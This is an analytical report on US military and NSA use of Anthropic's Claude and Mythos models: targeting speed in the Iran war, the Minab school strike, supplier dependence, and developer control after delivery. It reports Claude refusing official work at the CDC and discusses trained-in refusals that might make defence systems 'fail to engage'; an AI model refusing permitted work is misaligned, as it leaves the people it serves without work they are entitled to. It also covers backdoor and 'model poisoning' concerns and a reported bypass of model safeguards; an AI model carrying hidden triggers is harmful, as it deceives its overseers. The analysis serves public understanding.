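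Of the reported uses of Claude in Iran, simulation has the weakest support. Former Pentagon officials told CBS News that AI can help the military war-game scenarios to reduce casualties and choose effective weapons, but they were describing AI's capabilities rather than Claude's use in Iran.

The military has confirmed much less on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said that AI helps his staff process data in seconds while commanders keep the final decisions, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that it was unclear how and how much US forces were using Maven in Iran. Stanley's talk that month partly explained how they were using it, but the extent of its use is still unclear.

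### How much of the speed came from AI

The figures for the pace of strikes come from the military. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Pentagon briefing on 2 March reported in *'Just Beginning'* (2026). CENTCOM had hit 5,500 by 11 March, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Arms Control Association puts the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. Vision of Humanity attributes both the first-day figure and the 13,000 to CENTCOM.

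| Period | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 11 days, to 11 March | 4,500 | about 410 |
| Next 26 days | 7,500 | about 290 |

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but gives no earlier figure. In Manson's book, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency makes a similar claim, crediting image recognition with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them.

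These figures are weaker evidence of Claude's contribution to the first day than they seem. If Maven could already process 1,000 targets a day without a language model, the number of opening strikes was close to what the older system could handle. Planners reject some of the targets they process, so Claude may have helped them get through a longer list, but they also had much more than a day to prepare it.

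General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes resulted from "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Albergotti describes a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Bases, headquarters and factories don't move, so staff could have chosen most such targets, matched weapons to them and had lawyers review them long before the war. The first day's total may therefore reflect how many aircraft and missiles were in position more than how fast anyone could find targets.

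The falling daily strike rate fits this explanation. US forces struck fastest when they had a prepared target list, and more slowly once they had to rely more on new information. But this is weak evidence, because the rate would also fall if missiles ran short or the most important targets were already gone.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a better test, because the United States fought it without Maven. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI* describes the Iran campaign as perhaps larger and faster than any US operation since then. An army with enough people can therefore sustain a high tempo without modern AI. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the 2003 campaign's cell for urgent targets. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had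 more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and most of the gain came before Claude reached classified networks. But even if the real reduction in staff were 25-fold rather than 100-fold, it would still be very large.

AI probably contributed more after the first day, when forces had to find launchers that had moved and assess what they had already hit. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that the next strike could follow in under four hours. The table shows about 410 US targets a day for that period, so "most" looks a little high unless he was including Israeli strikes. Nobody has published an estimate of what the same staff could have done without Maven, so any percentage of the speed credited to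 AI would be a guess.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A Bloomberg article published in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

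The Pentagon has not released its report on the strike. In October 2026 one of its officials said the investigation was ongoing, although others told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for several months. The public therefore knows of the findings only through people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources told CNN the same, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

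A US intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but did not update its entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asks why the school stayed on the target list for years after the warning.

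The last checks before the strike also failed. The Los Angeles Times could not establish whether CENTCOM had asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting of the target. According to KEYT, CNN's sources said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had been asked to join an initial, more superficial review. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

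In March, former officials told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame. The base would have been a deliberate target, which staff select in advance, while AI was mostly helping with moving or unknown targets at the time. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images and even an internet search turned up the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also calls Claude an unlikely primary cause. CBS News could not verify that Claude had played any part in the strike.

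In September, however, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and old imagery. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a Hindustan Times article relaying Bloomberg's investigation, says some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

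Investigators reportedly found that people had assumed the software would catch a certain kind of mistake. That is narrower than the claim that AI chose the school, and none of the findings in these reports attributes the error to Claude. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all, which is consistent with both the reported finding and Palantir's denial.

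If CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are both right, some staff were relying on software to warn them about old intelligence while senior officers were ignoring warnings they already had. Better software would have helped with only the first problem.

Defense One argued in March that targeting had become too fast for the military to verify its targets. The later reports support part of this. Haste seems to have removed the last good chance to correct the false entry, but it did not create the entry, which was years older than the war.

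### Organisations and machines

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar at Georgia Tech and former US Navy intelligence officer, argues that success or failure in war usually depends on the people who use machines, according to the university's summary of his view. In The Conversation, he points out that Claude is only a few years old, while the infrastructure and skilled staff that let the military use it took decades of investment.

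Minab is strong evidence for Lindsay's argument. An analyst had noticed the change, but nobody acted on the information because of how the military had organised its databases. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The choice of which AI to build is also organisational. Just Security's contributor, who used to work at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, found no Pentagon programme to develop AI for reducing civilian harm, in a year when the department's AI budget exceeded $13 billion.

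Others believe AI changed the campaign itself. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security spoke of an "age of AI warfare", according to The Week. Montgomery told CBS News that AI was doing days of analysis at a scale no earlier campaign had matched, though he added that the United States could fight without it. Manson accepts that commanders make the final decision, but says the process leading up to it now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding, according to GZERO Media.

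Manson's argument is compatible with much of Lindsay's. When 20 people can prepare the targets that once needed 2,000, a commander can use the spare capacity to check each target more carefully or to strike more of them. The commander still makes that choice, but the software makes striking more targets much easier, and a government that wants an overwhelming first day is likely to do so. Their disagreement is about whether a different organisation with the same software would have chosen differently. The exercises don't resolve this, because they measured how much a small cell could do, not how many errors it caught.

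The two sides are also partly measuring different things. The number of targets struck measures the campaign's daily progress, while Lindsay is concerned with success or failure in war. Joshi, cited by Defense One, sees "operational excellence" in the strikes but no mechanism connecting the targets to the aims of the war. Maven can rank the missiles that could reach a building, but planners still have to work out what destroying the building would achieve.

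## What makes a military dependent on an AI supplier

A military depends on an AI supplier if losing it would do real damage before anyone could fill the gap. US forces used Claude while fighting in Iran, even though the Pentagon was under orders to remove it, which could reflect either dependence or just heavy use. Four tests help to measure dependence: whether a substitute exists, how long switching would take, what it would cost, and what the military would lose in the meantime.

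Suppose the staff watching the flour mill use a language model to summarise every report on the town. If a second model on the same network could take over that afternoon, they hardly depend on the first. Another team might use a model only once a month, to look for flaws in the software that guards its network. If no other tool finds those flaws and a replacement would take a year to install, that team is far more dependent on its model than the staff who use theirs heavily.

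A military's dependence on a supplier can also differ between its networks. Analysts whose network has no internet connection can't use a rival's public web chatbot as a substitute.

### The "whoa moment"

The Pentagon had potential substitutes for Anthropic's Claude well before the dispute. In July 2025 it gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). But at the end of February 2026 Claude was still the only model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. A senior Pentagon official told CBS that xAI's model Grok was also usable in a classified setting, which suggests that Grok had been approved for those networks but was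 not yet running on them.

On a podcast in March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon's leaders grasped the risk of depending on an AI supplier only after the January raid on Venezuela (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). By his account, Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether the operation had used its model. Michael wondered what would happen in the next such raid if the software went down, a guardrail was triggered or the model refused. He raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and it became "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon".

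Anthropic has described its question as routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Ma paraphrases the question without quoting it, so outsiders cannot judge its tone. A company that sells through an integrator may have few other ways to learn how customers use its product, but an officer who has just sent people into a foreign capital may take the question as a warning.

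The Pentagon and Anthropic kept failing to address each other's points. In February, a senior administration official complained in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier, or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never tried to limit use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner". MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI* also carries Michael's reply, in which he accused Anthropic of lying and said he wanted to shoot down enemy drone swarms without calling Amodei for permission.

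Michael told the podcast story within days of the formal designation, when he had a strong incentive to make the danger sound serious. But the dependence was real whatever Anthropic meant by its question, because even a cooperative supplier can have an outage, the first item on his list. In September he acknowledged that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". As an example, he imagined the Pentagon relying entirely on Google's Gemini, or some other model, that then fell behind its rivals.

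### Taking Claude out

On 27 February President Trump announced that the government did not need Anthropic's technology and that the Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to stop using it. That was a rough official answer to the second test.

In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered military commanders to remove Anthropic's AI technology. Commanders had 180 days to comply, and contractors had the same time to stop using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant an exemption, for mission-critical activities "where no viable alternative exists". Counted from the date of the memo, the 180 days ended on 2 September. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the deadline as 30 September, and it is unclear when or why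 the date moved.

In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The same week, a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that his service would use Maven without Claude, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. So Maven could run without Claude, but removing Claude during a war was evidently harder.

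Switching AI suppliers quickly can leave users with an older model, even for an office chatbot, which is about the easiest system to replace. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls outdated.

Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic, and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". The replacements he mentioned were OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was the official responsible for the change, and he offered no test results to support these impressions.

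On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that Claude was still being used a week earlier, in intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran, and multiple sources said it was inside Maven. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

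That conflicts with Michael's "months ago". The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, and most were anonymous. Michael spoke on the record but had an interest in showing quick success. Both accounts could be true if "transitioned" meant a replacement was running in Maven while some users stayed with Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

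The removal took 220 days, from Trump's announcement to the October statement. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries the same unqualified statement from a department spokesperson. Michael was more guarded in November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not doing so for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. Since May he has also treated Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong cyber abilities, as a separate, government-wide matter.

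The cost of switching suppliers is unknown. The $200 million contracts are ceilings for new work, so they are a poor guide to it. Contractors pay part of the cost, because a company whose contract includes the exclusion has to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether Anthropic's technology is in anything it delivers. According to Mondaq, the ban applies to work on the contract, so the same company may be able to keep using Claude elsewhere in its business.

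It is also hard to judge what the military would have lost without Claude, because it never had to work without it. Amodei had offered to help with a smooth transition, and Trump had threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. The company's models kept running while engineers installed their replacements. If Claude had stopped overnight in March, Maven's map, data feeds and damage assessment would probably have kept working, since all three predate its language models. Staff would have gone back to reading the reports themselves. If Katrina Manson's figures are right, Maven could still have processed about 1,000 targets a day, as many as US forces struck on the busiest known day of the war.

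### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency began using a new Anthropic model while the rest of the Department of War was removing the old one. *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report from April, cites two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive cyber abilities too dangerous for a wide release. It was unclear how the agency was using the model, but most of the other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

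The NSA kept Mythos partly because it was short of chips. In May The New York Times reported that the intelligence agencies had too few of Nvidia's latest Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* summarises the report and adds that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved the arrangement. The contract being prepared at the time had its own terms on Americans' data.

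Chips matter because a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. For example, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each fills 1,000 gigabytes, which takes 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or six with 190. Engineers can spread a big model over many older chips, but the chips then spend more of their time passing data to one another, which slows the answers. A classified network can use only the chips installed in a cleared building, whereas an ordinary company can rent newer ones from a cloud provider.

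The NSA needed more than new chips to gain a second supplier. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency, so OpenAI and the NSA also needed a separate deal, according to the Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House approved a request for $9 billion, which The Next Web describes as emergency funding for classified data centres, but Congress still had to agree. The Next Web concludes that the NSA used Anthropic's model because it had no alternative. This conclusion is fair for classified networks in the short term, though it rests on one newspaper's reporting about secret work. The agencies and the companies declined to comment or did not reply.

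In June the NSA's access failed because of a government order, which had little to do with chips or with Anthropic's terms. The export-control directive, issued on 12 June, suspended access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its general-purpose version, Fable 5. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval*. Two people told Defense One that some NSA analysts then heard they would lose Mythos (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One of the two thought the agency might keep earlier versions under older arrangements.

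The NSA's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find vulnerabilities before attackers do, reportedly lost the model altogether. Their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for security work. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and by late August the administration had lifted the limits that affected the NSA. So for a time, another part of the government restricted the agency's access to a product that it wanted and the supplier was willing to provide.

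"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. How much the NSA depends on a supplier varies greatly with the kind of access it has. If it uses a model through a service the company runs, it needs that company every day. If the model is installed in a government data centre, the NSA needs the company less often, mainly for updates and support. It depends on the company least if it has access only for security tests, because its daily work doesn't require the model.

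| Test | The Pentagon and Claude, February 2026 | The NSA and Mythos, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Several on the market, none running on classified networks | Reportedly none that its classified chips could run |
| Time to switch | 220 days, as it turned out | Unknown; it needed new chips and a new contract |
| Cost | Unpublished | Unpublished; the intelligence agencies' chip request was $9 billion |
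| Loss in the meantime | Probably small, because Claude stayed in use | Some security testing in June; the damage is not public |

For a few months, the NSA was probably more dependent on Anthropic than the Pentagon was, at least for the one kind of work it did with Mythos, even though the Pentagon used Claude every day in a war and the NSA's use of Mythos was still experimental in August, according to the Times.

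That work was mainly finding weaknesses in software. Current and former officials told the Times that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weak points in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised red-team exercise.

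None of this shows that Mythos is used on intercepted messages. The model may help signals intelligence indirectly, since a hole in a foreign network can be a way to collect communications from it, but that is an inference. The closest to direct evidence is what David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September. He said the agency was exploring how AI could help it sort through far more material, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expected analysts to compare scattered pieces of information much faster than the days or weeks it now takes. He named no model, and he was talking about the near future. No official has said publicly that the NSA already depends on a commercial language model to read its intercepts.

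### Where the dependence comes from

A military can depend on one AI supplier even when it has contracts with several, because officers can't use a model on a secret network until it has permission to run there. The Pentagon signed with four developers on the same day in 2025, and more than seven months later only one had a model in classified use. Michael contacted OpenAI after the Venezuela raid, brought in xAI as well, and was still trying to get Google approved in March. Clearance is slow, but developers mostly go through it only once, so this source of dependence largely disappears once several models are cleared.

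Chip limits are harder to fix because adding chips takes money from Congress, electrical power and space in secure buildings. They also restrict which models a military can use, and no contract can change that. The supplier can also run short of computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that White House officials believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors when they rejected its plan to open Mythos to about 70 more companies. A supplier's capacity matters to any agency that reaches a model through the company's own servers, which it shares with other customers.

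Integration probably slowed the removal of Claude more than anything else. To replace a model, engineers have to repeat the work of connecting it to databases, setting its permissions and tuning their instructions to its behavior, and then test the replacement. Michael said that Claude had become "deeply embedded" partly because rival companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside the customer.

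An anonymous US official told Vincent that, at home on a paid Claude account, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that difference may be due to integration rather than the quality of the models. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or put the model in their inbox. An excellent replacement model that is poorly connected to a command's systems could therefore set the command back further than a mediocre one that is well connected.

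A military can also come to depend on a supplier through the skills of its staff, which are easier to overlook. Another official told Vincent that subordinates had to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, because they needed to learn to work with a model. Much of that skill carries over to other models, but knowledge of a particular model's typical mistakes does not, so analysts who had learned Claude's had to start again with ChatGPT. A former senior official told the BBC that there was concern inside the department about moving to OpenAI and other tools. A team that forgets how to work through a pile of reports by hand is more deeply dependent, because it needs a model, though perhaps not a particular supplier's.

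### Remedies

Michael's remedy is to use several suppliers. He told the podcast that he wanted all of them, on exactly the same terms, "because I need redundancy". A national security directive in June also encouraged the government to buy from a diverse group of companies. Using several suppliers is the quickest remedy, and it works well when a single developer refuses a job, has an outage or falls behind.

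Using several suppliers protects a military less when one cause can make all their models unavailable at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year for reasons of its own, and that there is also a 3% chance of an event that stops all of them. With one model, the chance of being left without any at some point in the year is about 7.9%. With three, it falls to about 3.0%, because the individual failures would all have to overlap. A fourth or fifth supplier would barely lower it further, because almost all of the remaining risk is shared.

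Palantir's software is one plausible source of that shared risk, because all the models that serve Maven reach officers through it. Removing Claude did not change this. Every command now uses Maven, and no public plan describes how long replacing it would take. Chips are another plausible source, since several models may compete for the same scarce supply. A backup model is useful only if it is already installed and tested and staff have practised with it. Otherwise the Pentagon would again have four contracts but only one working model, as it did in 2025.

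Banning a leading developer also leaves the military with fewer suppliers. Seventeen former senior national security officials argued this to a federal appeals court in October, in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of what it could lose through the exclusion. Michael responds that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, so the company could not serve as a backup for that work. Anthropic publicly describes much narrower limits, but his point holds for any use a supplier does rule out. It is a weaker reason to refuse the same supplier's help with other tasks, and the designation's legality is a separate question.

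An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so that anyone can download and run a copy. War on the Rocks published an argument for treating American open models as a defence asset, because disconnected networks need models they can run on their own hardware. Nobody can recall a copy that the NSA has already downloaded. The Chinese military has adopted DeepSeek's open models. But a downloaded copy still needs clearance, chips and integration, and it won't improve unless the developer publishes a better version or government engineers improve it. Open models may be most useful as a reserve, because a command that has just lost a stronger model would benefit greatly from a somewhat weaker one that can summarise reports the next morning.

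Governments could also build and own their models, as Israel's Unit 8200 did for spoken Arabic. Ownership removes the developer's veto and lets an agency train on secrets it would never give a company, but it makes the other shortages worse. US intelligence agencies did not have enough modern chips to run other people's models, and training a leading model takes far more computing than running one. Unit 8200 also still depended on outside suppliers, and Microsoft cut off some of its cloud services in 2025. A small model for one dialect or one type of signal looks like a more realistic government project than a rival to Claude or ChatGPT.

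### Allies that rely on American models

Allied governments depend on American companies and on the US government's permission. Some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, according to the BBC. Britain's counterparts to the NSA have said they can use Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. By June, Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

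The June export limits showed how easily users can lose such access. The administration briefly barred foreigners, including some of the people who had invented Mythos, from using it, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When the Commerce Department first relaxed the order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations. The government later lifted the ban on foreigners. It is unclear whether the British institute lost its access in the meantime.

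For a US ally, where its suppliers are based matters more than how many it has. Contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would protect a European ministry against a refusal by any one of them, but the US government could restrict exports from all three. Open-weight models that the ministry already holds, or a domestic developer, would protect it better. With either option, though, the ministry might have to accept a weaker model and could find it harder to work inside the American system that its officers use to share intelligence.

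## What a developer can control after delivery

After the raid on Venezuela, Emil Michael worried that Claude might stop working or refuse a request in the middle of an operation. Whether Anthropic could make that happen depends mostly on who controls the computers Claude runs on. A company that hosts its own model can change the model's behaviour or cut off a customer within minutes. If the model runs on the government's classified network, the company has handed over a copy and may have no connection to it. If the weights are open, anyone can run a copy, and the developer may not know who has one.

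### The means of control

A developer has six main ways to influence what customers do with its model. Few of them work equally well in all three settings.

| Means | Service the company hosts | Classified network the government runs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Works; the company can replace the model when it likes | Works, but stays fixed until the customer installs a new model | Works until a user retrains the model |
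| Filters | Work, and the company can adjust them daily | Work only if the customer runs them | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Works, within the company's privacy promises | Works only if the customer shares the records | Doesn't work |
| Contract terms | The company can suspend the account | The company can sue or end supply, if it learns of a breach | A licence, hard to enforce against unknown users |
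| Engineers on site | Possible | Possible, with clearances and the customer's consent | Only if a user hires them |
| Withholding the next version | Works; the company can also cut off the current one | Works slowly, because the installed copy keeps running | Works slowly, because published copies stay in use |

Training is the only technical means of control that works without a connection to the customer or the customer's help. The developer gives the model many requests of a kind it should refuse and rewards it for refusing. This habit is stored in the weights, so every copy has it. A user who has the weights can train the habit out, so training gives a developer little lasting control over an open model.

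A trained refusal also depends on what the request looks like, which may reveal little about its purpose. Suppose an officer asks a model to list everyone who phoned the flour mill this week and where they live. The request reads the same whether the callers are enemy soldiers or American citizens. A developer can train a model to refuse almost any request for a nerve agent recipe, but would have much more trouble training one to refuse only unlawful surveillance.

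A filter is a separate program that reads each prompt or answer, scores it for risk, and blocks it if the score is too high. Filters are easier to adjust than models, because the company can change the threshold without retraining. Monitoring can use the same scores, but it only keeps a record for someone to read later. It can reveal patterns that no single prompt would, such as an account that looks up thousands of people's movements over a month.

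Contract terms can cover the purpose of a request, which filters and training mostly can't. But on a classified network, the company may have no way to find out whether the terms have been broken.

Engineers who work alongside the customer might find out how it uses the system, and they can advise against a use or decline to build software for it. But they see only what the customer shows them, and secrecy rules generally stop them from telling colleagues without clearances, so the company could be unable to act on what they know.

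The last means, refusing to supply the next version, takes the longest to have an effect. The installed copy keeps working as well as it did before the refusal, though it gradually falls behind competing models. The customer can also refuse to install a new version, so on a government-run network neither the developer nor the customer can change the model alone.

### Claude Gov

The most detailed public account of such an arrangement is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the government and Anthropic agreed on or that one side had not disputed. The Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's role in the deployment ends once it gives the model to the department or one of the department's main contractors.

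The installed copy's weights don't change with use. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and it can't send a small update. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a full replacement, and the department decides whether to install it.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards are much weaker. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block the prompt or affect the model. Anthropic cannot read the scores, though an inspector inside the government could perhaps use them to look for misuse.

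The usage policy bound the department only by contract. Once the copy was installed, Anthropic could not enforce its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons by technical means, or directly see whether the department followed them.

This helps to explain a claim Michael made about the negotiations. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. If so, a commander would have had good reason to object to the term. But the call would have been a contractual duty, and the copy on the classified network had no way to check whether anyone had made it.

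Judge Lin took the technical facts from declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector. Both had an interest in the outcome. But the government had engineers who knew the system and a strong reason to contradict the executives, and it offered no contrary evidence. It also relied on one of the declarations to describe how the department tests models. The facts therefore seem fairly reliable, though no outside expert has publicly confirmed them.

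Officers may get different answers over time even though a delivered model's weights are static. An integrator such as Palantir can change the instructions sent with each prompt, the databases the model searches, or the version a team uses. If Claude's summaries changed overnight on a classified network, the integrator or the department would be a more likely cause than Anthropic.

### Michael's memorandum

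Michael described a very different system in his four-page memorandum of 2 March, which gave the reasons for the supply-chain risk designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned that the model would drift, getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that a "black box controlled by a hostile party" could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

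Anthropic would need a connection to the installed copy to interfere in the middle of an operation, and it has none. The government moved away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere this way within weeks. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. In May Anthropic argued in its final appeal brief that the department had "abandoned" part of its case, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*. By the summer, the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". She treated the government's failure to offer evidence of such access as a concession that the risk was unfounded.

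A static copy also cannot drift in the way Michael described, but a more ordinary kind of drift can make its summaries worse even though its weights are the same. The training data of a model built before a war doesn't include the names of units formed since, and the enemy may have changed its code words. This is a problem for a military, but it comes from too little contact with the developer rather than too much, since the usual remedy is a newer model.

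The concern about backdoors is harder to dismiss. A backdoor here is a behaviour that someone trains into a model before delivery and that stays dormant until a particular word, date or situation appears in a prompt. It needs no connection to the developer, and it would remain in a static copy. The government later raised a version of this concern, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. It called this "model poisoning".

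The government produced no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to. The department had started auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, but it did not claim to have found any tampering. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". At the same hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the kill switch and asked about the remaining concern, that the model was unpredictable.

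The argument that survived is that a developer can train a model to refuse things the customer wants, which is simpler than poisoning it and requires no secrecy. In September Katsas wrote for a divided court that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude would "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that building such restrictions into Claude counted as manipulating the product under the law in that case, whatever the motive.

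Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technically, while Katsas wrote that it could do so through training. The two statements can be reconciled because Lin was describing a copy that the department had already installed, and Katsas was concerned with what the company could build into a model beforehand. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. On Claude Gov's network, Anthropic cannot push an update to users by itself, because the department must first test and approve it.

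The damage a trained-in refusal would do depends on the model's job. An analyst who asks for a summary and gets a refusal can see what happened and read the reports herself. If a missile defence system called on the model automatically, people might not notice the refusal in time. A model that did a worse job without any visible sign would be even more dangerous, because the analyst would receive a plausible summary and have no reason to check the reports.

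### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government's best example of Claude refusing official work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025, Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC was using the general commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov.

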